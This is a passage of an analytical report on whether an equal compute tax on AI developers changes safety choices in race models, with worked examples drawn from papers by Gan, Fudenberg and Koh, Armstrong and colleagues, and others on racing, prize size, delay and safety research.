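Gan assumes that a lab's learning speed depends on the square root of the share of its compute that goes to safety. Under this assumption, a lab that keeps its safety share at 5 percent learns as fast per month after a 50 percent tax as before it, even though it has a third less compute. If learning speed depended on the square root of the amount of safety compute instead, the tax would slow the lab's learning by about 9 percent. Gan did not build the models to test a tax, and they give no reason to prefer either assumption.

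The direction of the effect depends only on the difference α − θβ, so an experiment would not need to estimate all three parameters. A developer could train a small and a large model with the same methods and the same share of compute for safety, and compare how often each one fails a safety test. Suppose the large model uses ten times the compute, and the odds of behaving safely are four to one for the small model and five to one for the large one. Then 10^(α − θβ) = 1.25, so α − θβ is about 0.1. If the developer kept its spending and safety share the same, a 50 percent tax would lower the small model's odds from 4 to 3.85 and its chance of behaving safely from 80 to 79.4 percent. If the large model did worse than the small one on the test, the tax would improve safety.

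The result would apply only to the methods and test used. Repeating the comparison with several safety shares would show whether the direction of the result depends on the share, which it cannot do under the model's power laws.

The amount of compute that safety work uses now suggests that a lab could reduce this uncertainty with little loss of performance. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic put about 6 percent of its research compute into safety in one week of 2026. At that share, a lab with 100 units of research compute would use 6 for safety and 94 for everything else. A 50 percent tax would leave the lab with 66.7 units. To keep 6 of them for safety, it would have to raise the safety share to 9 percent, which would leave 60.7 units for other research instead of 62.7. At β = 0.5, this would lower its performance by 1.6 percent. Even if its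 only rival did not do the same, its chance of winning an even race would fall only from 50 to 49.6 percent.

A tax combined with a rule that no lab may cut its safety compute would therefore sacrifice little speed. It would also remove the main way the tax can do harm in Jensen and colleagues' model. The rule would be hard to enforce, because regulators would have to tell safety research from capability research.

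### How the number of firms can decide the sign

Even if safety depended only on the share of compute, an equal tax could change the share that developers choose. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, whether extra resources for every firm raise or lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. The firms' expected payoff from AGI is positive below that value and negative above it, but they race in both cases.

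Dziuda explained why firms join the race in an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well race and hope to win. According to the same account, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. An equal cut in resources would therefore raise the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and lower it when there are many. An equal compute tax amounts to such a cut if firms can't raise their budgets to pay it.

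A simplified race, which is not the paper's own model, shows how the number of firms can have this effect. Suppose the prize is 100 and doom costs every firm 100. A firm that put everything into speed would need 20 months on average to reach AGI. A firm that puts half of its resources into speed needs twice as long, and the risk of doom if it wins equals the share it puts into speed. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. A 50 percent tax cuts every firm's resources by a third:

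| Number of firms | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm, no tax | Average time to AGI | Risk of doom once AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +17 | 3.8 → 5.6 years | 21.9% → 22.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 2.2 → 3.3 years | 25.0% → 25.0% |
| 6 | −17 | 1.0 → 1.5 years | 28.9% → 28.7% |

The value of AGI's arrival is a firm's expected payoff before anyone knows who will win. With two firms, there is a 78 percent chance of a safe prize, which each firm has half a chance of winning, and a 22 percent chance of doom, so AGI is worth 39 − 22 = 17 to each firm. With six firms, each firm's share of the prize is worth 12 and the risk of doom subtracts 29, so AGI is worth about −17.

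The tax slows the race, which changes what a firm gains from speeding up. In a slow race, AGI is otherwise a long way off, so a firm that speeds up mainly adds a chance of reaching it. With two firms, it expects 56 from a win, which is the expected prize of 78 minus an expected loss of 22 from doom. In a fast race, AGI is coming soon anyway, so a firm that speeds up mainly takes wins from its rivals. Doom is about as likely whoever wins, so the firm gains only a better chance of the prize. With two firms, half of the wins it adds would have gone to its rival, so its average gain per added win is half of 78, or 39.

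With two firms, speed is therefore worth more when the race is slow, so the tax makes them put a slightly larger share into it. With six firms, the figures are 42 in a slow race and 59 in a fast one, because most of a firm's added wins would otherwise have gone to another firm. The tax then makes speed less attractive, and the firms become slightly more careful.

The changes in risk here are less than one percentage point, though their size depends on the relationship between speed and doom. The delay is substantial, at more than a year and a half with two firms. If firms did not discount the future, the share they put into speed would not depend on their resources, so the tax would be neutral for any number of firms.

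The example also matches the paper's finding about splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms. If six firms shared the resources that two firms had, the risk of doom would rise from 22 to 28 percent, and AGI would arrive after 3.0 years on average instead of 3.8. In this example, adding firms raises the risk much more than the tax raises or lowers it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in both safety and new capability.

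Jensen and colleagues' model has no such threshold. In their race, someone always wins and developers don't care when, so the tax moves safety in the same direction whether there are two identical developers or twenty. If α, β and θ imply that the tax improves safety and there are few firms, the two models make different predictions. No published estimate shows which effect would be larger.

In the simplified race, the critical number of firms is 2 plus the value of the prize divided by a firm's loss from doom. If that loss is a tenth of the prize's value, the critical number is 12, and a race among three firms is far below it. If the loss is greater than the prize's value, the critical number is below 3, so an equal tax makes three firms more careful. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how much firms think they would lose in a catastrophe, and companies that expect to lose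 only their investors' money may consider that loss small.

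## Checking whether the tax changes what winning is worth

A tax can shrink the prize without changing safety choices. Developers weigh the winner's gain against what they would get if a rival won safely and what they would lose in a disaster. If all of these fall by the same percentage, no developer has a reason to change its precautions. If only the winner's gain falls, developers become more careful. Premise 3 of the neutrality claim, that the prize is fixed, is therefore stricter than it needs to be.

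### The winner's profit and the loser's

The winner needs compute to run its finished system for customers, so a tax on all compute reduces its profit. Suppose the winner has revenue of 100, spends 50 of it on compute and keeps 20 as profit. A 10 percent tax on compute would cut its profit by 5, or a quarter, unless it could raise its prices.

Let W be the value of winning and L the value to a developer of a rival's safe win. Enmity is then (W − L)/W. With W = 100 and L = 60 it is 0.4, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race, five developers who know nobody's capability (μ = 1) choose a safety of 0.50. Putting a tax that costs the winner or the losers about a tenth into their formula gives these results:

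| What the tax reduces | W | L | Enmity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Only the winner's gain | 90 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Both, by the same percentage | 90 | 54 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both, by the same amount | 90 | 50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Only the losers' gain | 100 | 54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Which row applies depends on what losers get after a rival wins. If they mainly get the benefits everyone gets, such as better medicines, the tax barely changes L, and developers become more careful. If they mainly keep selling weaker AI systems that run on the same taxed chips, L falls too. It may fall further than W, because a dominant winner can pass the tax on to its customers and a loser in a crowded market may not be able to. If L does fall further, developers become less careful.

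If losers get nothing, enmity is 1 whatever the prize, so shrinking the prize has no effect on safety. The same is true of the Tullock race in which developers buy capability. If the prize falls by a fifth for everyone, each developer spends a fifth less, and the odds and safety choices stay the same. This delays the race as much as a 25 percent tax on training compute would, which is about 1.7 months when compute grows 5x a year. A tax on running AI systems can therefore delay the race by shrinking the prize, without raising the cost of training.

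### Sharing the prize

How the tax revenue is spent also matters, because developers may value what it pays for. The best evidence comes from work on the windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to give away part of any extremely large profits. In the original proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), the share given away rises in brackets as a developer's profits grow relative to world output, but a developer should always gain by earning more.

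Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race. The winner gives away a share g of the prize. "Donation enmity", h, measures how little developers value the causes that receive it. At h = 0 a donation is worth as much to every developer as winning the money itself, and at h = 1 it is worth nothing. If the AI works, the payoffs are

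winner: (1 − g) + g(1 − h)

loser: (1 − g)(1 − e) + g(1 − h)

The donation adds the same amount, g(1 − h), to both payoffs, so it narrows the relative gap between winning and losing. Dividing both payoffs by the winner's gives a new enmity of e(1 − g)/(1 − gh). The size of the prize cancels because it multiplies every payoff equally.

A compute tax that takes a tenth of the prize is like a compulsory pledge with g = 0.1. In the five-developer example, if developers value the government's spending as much as their own profits, the tax lowers enmity from 0.40 to 0.36 and raises safety from 0.50 to 0.56. If they don't value the spending at all, safety stays at 0.50. This is the case in the table where both gains fall by the same percentage.

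Larger pledges can greatly reduce the risk of disaster in this model. Bova and colleagues study two developers with μ = 2 and e = 0.5 who know each other's capabilities during the race. Without a pledge, their formula gives a 23 percent probability of disaster. If both pledge the whole prize, neither has any reason to overtake the other, and both are completely safe. Each developer also expects to be better off than without the pledge if h is at most about 0.4. At h = 0.4, a safe prize that the winner gives away is worth 0.60 to each developer, while the race without a pledge is worth 0.58.

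With only half the prize pledged and h still at 0.4, the probability of disaster falls to 15 percent, but each developer's expected payoff also falls slightly, to 0.575. In this model, a very large pledge therefore works better than a moderate one, because safety responds so strongly to enmity.

Bova and colleagues also find that developers gain more from a pledge when the race is more dangerous, whether because of more developers, higher enmity or closer capabilities. Learning who is ahead often makes them even more eager to pledge. For example, at h = 0.4, if a leader would choose a safety of 0.5 without a pledge, pledging 62.5 percent of the prize is enough to make it completely safe and raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.75.

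These results assume that every developer joins and that the winner keeps its promise, although a winner with enormous profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. A tax solves the problem of getting every developer to join, but not the problem of an all-powerful winner. Developers also have no say over what the tax funds. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend the money on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Faivre and Cen point out that revenue may not reach its intended purpose unless the law earmarks it. Without evidence that the people who run AI companies value such spending almost as much as their own profits, it is sensible to assume that h is close to 1 and that spending the revenue does little for safety.

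Tan reaches a similar conclusion about sharing in the launch-timing game. In the earlier example, where the loser gets nothing, the leader launches at a value of 12.5 and expects to lose 10. If the loser gets a third, the trigger rises to 37.5, where the leader just breaks even. Taking money from the winner without giving it to the loser has a much weaker effect. A 10 percent tax on the leader's gain raises the trigger from 12.5 to 13.9.

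### A smaller prize against the same disaster

Extra compute may also make the prize larger, because a more capable system earns more. An equal tax then reduces the prize, while the loss from a disaster may stay the same.

In Tan's model, the harm from a disaster does not affect the launch decision, because it is the same whoever launches. But it matters to a developer choosing its own precautions, because a precaution makes a disaster less likely if that developer wins.

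The Tullock race with a safety choice shows the difference. Let the prize be P, let a disaster also cost every developer D, and let q be a rival's chance of winning. When equal developers lower safety s by a small amount ε, each considers two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by a proportion qε/(1 − s). A win is worth sP more to it than a rival's win, and D cancels out here, as it does in Tan's game.
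- When it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε, which costs it the prize and D together, or ε(P + D).

The two effects balance when

s = (P + D)/[(1 + q)P + D]

With two developers and P = D = 100, s is 0.80. If the tax cuts the prize P to 90 and leaves D at 100, s rises to 0.81. If the tax also cuts D to 90, perhaps because a less capable system does less damage, s stays at 0.80. When D = 0, s equals 1/(1 + q), so changing the prize does not change s.

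The effect is larger when developers can enlarge the prize by buying more compute. Suppose the prize grows with the fourth root of the winner's capability, so that a system 16 times as capable earns twice as much. Precautions now reduce the prize a developer would win as well as its chance of winning, so safety starts lower, at 0.73 when P and D are both 100. A 50 percent tax leads developers to buy less compute, which shrinks the prize and gives them even less reason to buy compute. The prize settles at about 86, safety rises to 0.74, and the probability of disaster falls from 27.3 to 25.8 percent.

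This channel makes the tax slightly helpful only if harm grows more slowly with capability than profit does. If a system twice as capable earned 20 percent more and could do twice the damage, the tax would reduce developers' own loss from a disaster, D, more than the profit from winning, P, and developers would take fewer precautions. The channel also disappears if developers estimate D to be close to zero.

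### A prize that arrives later

Even if the tax doesn't change the size of the prize, developers receive it later, which makes it worth less to them now. At current growth rates, a 50 percent tax causes a three-month delay. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that delay multiplies the prize's present value by 1.1^(−0.25), a reduction of about 2.4 percent.

A 2.4 percent loss is too small to change safety much. In the five-developer example, if W alone fell by that much, safety would rise from 0.50 to 0.52. But L would also arrive three months later, so enmity would not change. In the Tullock race, if developers discounted the prize but not the disaster, safety would rise from 0.800 to 0.802. A company that discounts the future at 30 percent a year would lose about 6 percent of the prize's value, which is still small.

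Longer delays reduce the value of winning more. With flat budgets, a 50 percent tax delays a leader due to finish at 24 months by 12 months and a rival due at 30 months by 15. At a 10 percent annual discount rate, the prize is then worth about 9 percent less to the leader and 11 percent less to the rival. Even so, in the two-firm example based on the AGI race model, a delay of almost two years changed the risk of doom by only half a percentage point.

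A longer race can also make the prize larger. Suppose the winner's advantage over the losers is a monopoly that lasts until a rival catches up. The monopoly lasts as long as before if the tax delays everyone by the same number of months, but if budgets are flat, a six-month lead becomes nine months. If a six-month monopoly is worth the 40 by which W exceeds L, a nine-month monopoly would be worth 60. W would rise to 120, enmity would rise to 0.50, and safety in the five-developer race would fall from 0.50 to 0.40. This works against the benefit found earlier, that a leader that knows it is ahead can use a longer lead to take more precautions.

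### Sales that pay for the next round of compute

So far we have assumed that the prize comes at the end of the race, but AI companies earn money during the race and spend much of it on more compute. A tax reduces the compute they can buy, so they can sell less and then buy less compute the next time.

Suppose that without the tax, a developer's compute would grow 5x a year, with half the money for it coming from investors and half from the previous year's sales. Investors stick to their plans under the tax, and each year's sales are proportional to the developer's compute that year. After one year of a 50 percent tax, the developer has 67 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. After two years it has 56 percent, because its sales are also lower than they would have been, and the figure eventually settles at 50 percent. At that point, the tax delays the developer as much as a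 100 percent tax would delay one funded only by investors.

The tax may also cover the compute that serves customers. If this reduces the sales money left for reinvestment by a fifth, the eventual delays are:

| What the tax covers | All money from investors | Half from sales |
|---|---|---|
| Training, at 50% | 3.0 months | 5.2 months |
| Serving customers only | None | 1.4 months |
| Both | 3.0 months | 5.9 months |

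If all the money came from sales, the delay would keep growing. Compute would grow 3.3x a year instead of 5x, and arrivals at 24 and 30 months would move to about 32 and 40, widening the gap from six months to eight. If complete precautions take 12 months, capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety would rise from 0.50 to 0.67.

Developers differ in how much they depend on sales, and this can reverse the effect. If the leader funds half its compute from sales while its rival relies on investors, the leader's six-month advantage could shrink to 3.8 months, and its safety would fall to 0.32. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft make large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. The unprofitable companies must already raise part of their money from investors, which protects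 them somewhat. But investors probably look at sales when deciding how much to invest, so the split in the example likely understates how much funding depends on sales.

### Safety that pays for itself in the market

In the race models, precautions slow a developer down, so a smaller prize tends to make it more careful or has no effect on its care. A developer might also invest in safety because customers pay for it, in which case a smaller market makes it less careful.

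Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. An example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Accidents cost the firms money, and both they and the provider can pay for safety training, which takes data and computing. When the firms do some of this training themselves, the total amount is

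(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here λ is the cost of safety training per data point, b is how costly accidents are, β is how quickly training reduces them, and A is how much a firm's profit depends on its costs. A falls when the cost of running the model rises, because firms then sell less and have fewer sales to lose.

A compute tax can enter this formula through the cost of running the model and the cost of safety training. Suppose β = 1, a firm's cost per unit is half the highest price any customer would pay, and a fifth of that cost is compute for running the model. A 50 percent tax on that compute reduces sales by a tenth and safety training by about 5 percent. If compute also makes up half the cost of safety training and is taxed at the same rate, safety training falls by about 15 percent in total. Tsoy doesn't work through a tax, but the paper's general result is that total safety investment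 never rises when running costs or safety-training costs go up, and never falls when the market grows.

An equal tax on everyone's safety training also raises the provider's share of that training. As long as the firms still do some, the amount the provider does depends on the ratio between its training costs and theirs. The tax doesn't change that ratio, so the provider trains as much as before and the entire reduction comes from the firms.

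In the model, competition pushes firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, but it also lowers their profits and therefore their ability to invest. Subsidies for safety training raise total investment in safety, and Tsoy suggests that higher taxes on the industry could pay for part of them. A compute tax that funded such a subsidy would be less likely to reduce safety than one whose revenue went elsewhere.

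Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic answers and bad advice, but excludes catastrophic risks. It also has only one provider, so there is no race between AI developers. For the neutrality claim, the lesson is that a tax can make ordinary products less safe while leaving precautions against disaster unchanged, or even strengthening them. A government that judged the tax by the number of chatbot accidents could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how it affects the race.

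### Does the tax include inference?

The most useful thing to check about a proposed tax is whether it covers inference, the compute that runs finished models for customers. A tax on training alone raises the cost of racing, but it changes the value of winning only if it delays the winning system or makes it less capable. A tax that includes inference also takes part of the winner's profit and part of the sales revenue that finances the race.

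| What the tax covers | Training | Inference | Effect on the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Yes | No | Small, through capability and delay |
| Tokens sold to users | No | Yes | Reduces profit from serving customers |
| Purchases of data-centre compute | Yes | Yes | Reduces profit and makes training dearer |
| Data centres' electricity | Yes | Yes | The same, if operators pass the tax on |

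The table follows Faivre and Cen's comparison of tax bases and adds the effects on the prize. They warn that a tax on tokens would miss most of the work of building models such as GPT and Claude. A tax on purchases of data-centre compute would cover that work, but companies might avoid it by building their own data centres.

Some supporters of token taxes want to avoid slowing development. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on the price of tokens, paid only on final consumption, so a chatbot one business sells to another would be exempt. They argue that this avoids distorting AI development. The tax would still reduce the winner's profit from consumers and, by the reasoning above, could slow the race a little by shrinking budgets. Both effects would be small if most of the prize came from selling to businesses.

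A tax that leaves out inference also gives developers a reason to use more inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a system that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. Existing rules based on compute thresholds all count training and ignore inference. A tax modelled on them would not cover the inference that replaced training, so it would delay developers by less than the formula predicts.

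The main American proposals would also tax inference, at least when a developer rents its compute. The white paper behind Senator Ron Wyden's draft, from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), describes a low single-digit tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators, whatever their customers use the compute for. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10 percent of gross revenue, according to Mayer Brown. These rates are much lower than the 50 percent in the examples, but they apply to revenue, so they take a much larger share of profit. An operator that makes 20 dollars of profit on every 100 dollars of revenue would lose half that profit to a 10 percent tax if it couldn't pass the tax on. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, which opposes the bill, says that even the low single-digit rate could push total taxes above 100 percent of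 profits in some parts of the country.

Those are operators' profits, but the prize in a race model is the developer's profit. If operators pass on all of a 10 percent tax, the developer at the start of this section, which spends half its revenue on compute, loses about a quarter of its profit. It loses less if its customers accept higher prices. Anyone adding such a tax to a race model therefore needs separate estimates of how much the winner and the losers could pass on to their customers.

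## Checking what does not slow down with the developers

If a tax slowed everything in the race by the same proportion, including training, testing, launches and sales, developers would face the same choices as before. But under a compute tax, several things continue at their old speed. Safety researchers keep learning, investors still discount the future at the same yearly rate, and systems already in use can still cause harm every month.

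Suppose the tax cuts every developer's speed to a fraction k of what it was. If time is measured in units of 1/k months, developers advance as far in one unit as they used to in a month, but anything that happens at a fixed rate per month happens 1/k times as fast per unit. If speed is proportional to compute, a 50 percent tax makes k two-thirds, and each of these rates is 1.5 times as high. The taxed race is therefore equivalent to an untaxed race with faster safety learning, a higher discount rate and a greater hazard, and developers may choose differently in it.

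If compute grows steadily, developers instead lose a few months once, as the delay formula describes, and the processes that do not slow down with them get that much extra time.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and the hazard grows with the distance between them.

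Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Firms that race go at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may wait for it. Firms that are level at the threshold then move at speed g and stay safe.

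Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly as much as the actual, growing hazard does. Dividing it by 1 − g, the speed at which racing firms pull away from safety, gives a measure of danger, m:

- Pacing is an equilibrium if m is at least α − β.
- Racing is an equilibrium if m is at most α.

Pacing fails at low m because a firm can always break away and race. Even if its rival follows, the firm's profit grows by α − β for each extra unit of capability, which outweighs the danger. Racing persists up to a higher m because a leader that slows down alone loses α for each unit of capability it gives up, while its rival advances anyway.

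Between the two limits, both pacing and racing are equilibria. In one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5, m = 1.8), two firms tied at the threshold would each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, so both prefer to pace. But if the rival always races, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both paced.

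### A lower top speed

The paper does not consider a tax. Because development costs nothing in the model, an equal tax can enter only as a lower top speed, k instead of 1. The change of units turns this into the original game with g, r and the hazard all divided by k, and so higher. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress and a higher hazard favour pacing, while a higher discount rate favours racing. Because these effects oppose each other, the paper's results for each one alone do not settle the total effect.

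Another of their results does settle it. They prove that if the firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together from the threshold, they also do at least as well as on any other path they could follow side by side. The tax lowers the top speed, which removes some of those paths and adds none. The pacing path remains possible as long as k is above g. So if pacing was an equilibrium before the tax, it still is afterwards.

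By the same reasoning, the tax cannot create a racing equilibrium. Suppose a leader would rather slow down than race against a rival that always races. The tax lowers the leader's top speed, so it has fewer fast paths to choose from. The tax also slows the rival, so the leader's profits shrink more slowly, which has the same effect as greater patience and favours pacing.

In the simplest case, the hazard jumps to a constant λ₀ as soon as a firm passes the threshold. Pacing is then an equilibrium if λ₀ is at least (k − g)(α − β), and racing is an equilibrium if λ₀ is at most (k − g)α. Both limits fall as the tax lowers k, and neither depends on the discount rate.

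In the example with m = 1.8, the hazard rises steadily with the distance above the threshold. The table below shows the effects of a 50 percent tax. The last column assumes that the tax slows safety progress as much as it slows the firms.

| | No tax | Taxed, safety keeps its pace | Taxed, safety slows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety speed as a share of top speed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Discount rate per unit of time | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
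| Danger, m | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.86 |
| Is pacing an equilibrium? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is racing an equilibrium? | Yes | No | Yes |

If safety work keeps its pace, any tax above about 30 percent removes the racing equilibrium. The neutrality claim therefore fails in this case, and safety improves, even though the tax treats both firms alike. A lighter tax leaves both equilibria in place, and the model does not determine which one the firms would play.

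The tax might also make cheating harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only after a lag L, because new models stay inside the company at first. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival notices. The tax cuts that lead to L(k − g), a third as large in this example.

### When safety slows too

The benefit depends on the assumption that safety progress does not slow down. In the table, m rises by 0.34 if safety progress keeps its pace and by only 0.06 if it slows.

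With other numbers, m can fall. In another of the paper's examples, safety moves at 0.9 of the firms' top speed and m is 2.02, so racing is not an equilibrium. If a 50 percent tax slowed safety as much as the firms, m would fall to 1.87 and racing would become an equilibrium. The heavier discounting is decisive here because it makes firms care less about dangers that build up slowly. If safety kept its pace, any tax above about 11 percent would leave both firms too slow to outrun the threshold.

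*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a serious argument that slowing AI development would also slow safety research. On this view, alignment researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and they may also need those systems as assistants. OpenAI, for example, once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems.

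Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that slower development leaves more time at each level of capability. If firms race twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Under a tax that makes k two-thirds, each generation would last 1.5 times as long.

The two positions depend on different assumptions about how safety research advances. If researchers learn something only when a new system arrives, safety research slows in the same proportion as the firms, as in the last column of the table. If they keep learning from a system for as long as they have it, a delay means they know more by the time the next one arrives. The second assumption seems closer to how research works, although the tax may also make safety experiments more expensive.

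Some safeguards clearly take calendar time to develop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to legislation, political agreements between the United States and China, and institutions that need time to adapt to new technology. Better AI may help a little with these, but it can't speed them up as much as it speeds up research.

### Three labs and the value of a month

In Gan's model, safety knowledge also grows with calendar time, but the three labs choose how much compute to put into research, and the prize depends on when each lab finishes the takeoff period. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

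Gan measures risk by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards. A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the 75 percent he assumes for racing labs corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The "value of a month" is how much one more month of delay lowers H.

A lab slows down only if the value of a month is high enough to make up for what it loses by waiting. Three things determine how high that is:

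- Discounting, which requires 0.0025 a month.
- The shared danger, which adds 0.005, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates.
- The prize, which adds 0.075, because a lab that waits loses odds to its rivals.

Racing labs therefore accept a month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.083, while under a common rule for all three, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. This is why they finish in 18 months and the best common rule takes 69. If the common rule also made every lab put a quarter of its compute into safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent instead of about 6 percent.

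None of the three numbers depends on the price or the amount of compute, so an equal tax gives no lab a reason to accept a slower race.

### Whether the labs would cancel the tax

Gan does not model a tax, but one would enter his equations through installed compute. Research speed depends on a lab's research share multiplied by its installed compute, whereas safety learning does not depend on the amount of compute. A tax that halved every lab's compute would have the same effect as halving each lab's research share, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 22.1 months. The delay is fairly short because compute doubles every six months in his scenario and research speed rises only with the square root of research compute.

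But the labs can simply raise their research shares, and in this model they would. At the slower pace, a further month of delay is worth less to them than 0.083, so each wants to speed up. They regain their old pace when the research share has risen by the same factor as the price of compute. With safety fixed at 5 percent, the share cannot exceed 95 percent. Putting a tax into Gan's formulas gives these results:

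| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 50% tax, shares unchanged | 50% | 20.3 months | 70% |
| 50% tax, labs adjust | 75% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 100% tax, shares unchanged | 50% | 22.1 months | 66% |
| 100% tax, labs adjust | 95% | 18.3 months | 74% |

When labs adjust, a tax of up to 90 percent changes neither their speed nor the risk. This goes further than the neutrality claim, under which the tax still causes a delay. To stretch the takeoff period to 30 months, the tax would have to make compute about 12 times as expensive.

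The adjustment takes compute away from customers. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, of which 45 serve customers. After a 50 percent tax it has 67 units and uses only 13 for customers. Labs in Gan's model have no reason to avoid this, because their payoffs leave out customer revenue. Real labs need that revenue to buy more compute, so they would probably offset only part of the tax, and the result would lie somewhere between the rows of the table.

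The model does not determine how much compute labs would move from customers to research, or even whether the research share would rise. That depends on how quickly revenue falls as a lab withdraws compute from its customers. If withdrawing the last units would lose a lot of revenue, a lab might protect its sales and cut research instead.

The model also cannot fully test the neutrality claim, because Gan fixes the safety share instead of letting labs choose it. It shows only whether labs would choose to go slower, which is one kind of precaution.

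The tax would do more if combined with a safety rule. In Gan's model, when every lab must put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the labs raise their research share to 75 percent, the most the rule allows. By his formulas, the takeoff period is then 15.8 months, shorter than without the rule. Adding a 50 percent tax would slow the labs, because they have no more compute to move into research. The takeoff period would return to 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 53.6 to 46 percent. The example exaggerates, because these labs would have no compute left for customers, but it shows why it matters how much compute a lab can still move into research.

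A tax could also work by changing the contest. If it drove out one of the three labs, the remaining two would put 11 percent of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53 percent. The probability would be 49 percent if the prize fell by two-thirds while the value of each lab's existing business stayed the same. If that value fell in the same proportion as the prize, the labs would race as hard as before.

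### More knowledge against longer exposure

When no developer changes its choices, delay lowers the probability of disaster only if the extra learning reduces it by more than the longer exposure raises it.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A complete pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from the existing models keeps adding up.

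In Gan's scenario, a year of safety learning at the usual pace cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. For labs racing at full speed, one more month of delay adds about 0.026 to cumulative hazard through longer exposure and removes about 0.108 through extra knowledge, a net reduction of about 0.082. If the same danger were packed into a nine-month takeoff period, a month of delay would add 0.064 and remove 0.110, a net reduction of only 0.046.

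If safety research taught nothing, full speed still carried a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and the labs kept their shares, a 50 percent tax would raise that probability to 76 percent instead of lowering it to 70 percent.

The probability also depends on when the tax starts. It is 70 percent if the tax starts with the takeoff period, when the models in use are already dangerous. If the tax had already been in force for years, each lab would begin the takeoff about 3.5 months later, with the same compute as without the tax, and then go through the same 18 months. It would spend no longer at any dangerous level but would have 3.5 more months of safety knowledge throughout. The probability would then fall to 64 percent, if knowledge gained before the takeoff protects as well as knowledge gained during it.

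Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how easily the direction can change. Suppose both firms always race and the hazard rises by 2 for each unit of distance above the threshold. The table gives the probability of a disaster by the time the firms have gained one unit of capability:

| Safety speed | No tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 65% |

When safety moves at half the firms' top speed, the tax lets it stay closer to them, which reduces the risk by more than the longer exposure adds. When safety moves at a fifth of their speed, the firms are far above the threshold anyway, and the tax mostly makes them spend longer there. For a small tax, the dividing line is a safety speed of one half. The tax always lowers the probability of a disaster by any given date, because the firms have not got as far. Comparing risks at the same capability makes sense for someone who thinks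 the world will reach advanced AI sooner or later, and comparing them at the same date suits someone who hopes to stop before then.

Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces danger, and Gan fits the rate of learning to the AI Futures Project's judgments. When he assumes a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, the value of a month of delay falls from 0.083 to 0.017.

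A tax in one country does not slow a rival in another. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes a foreign rival is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leading country stopped completely.

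## Checking whether one tax rate raises every developer's costs equally

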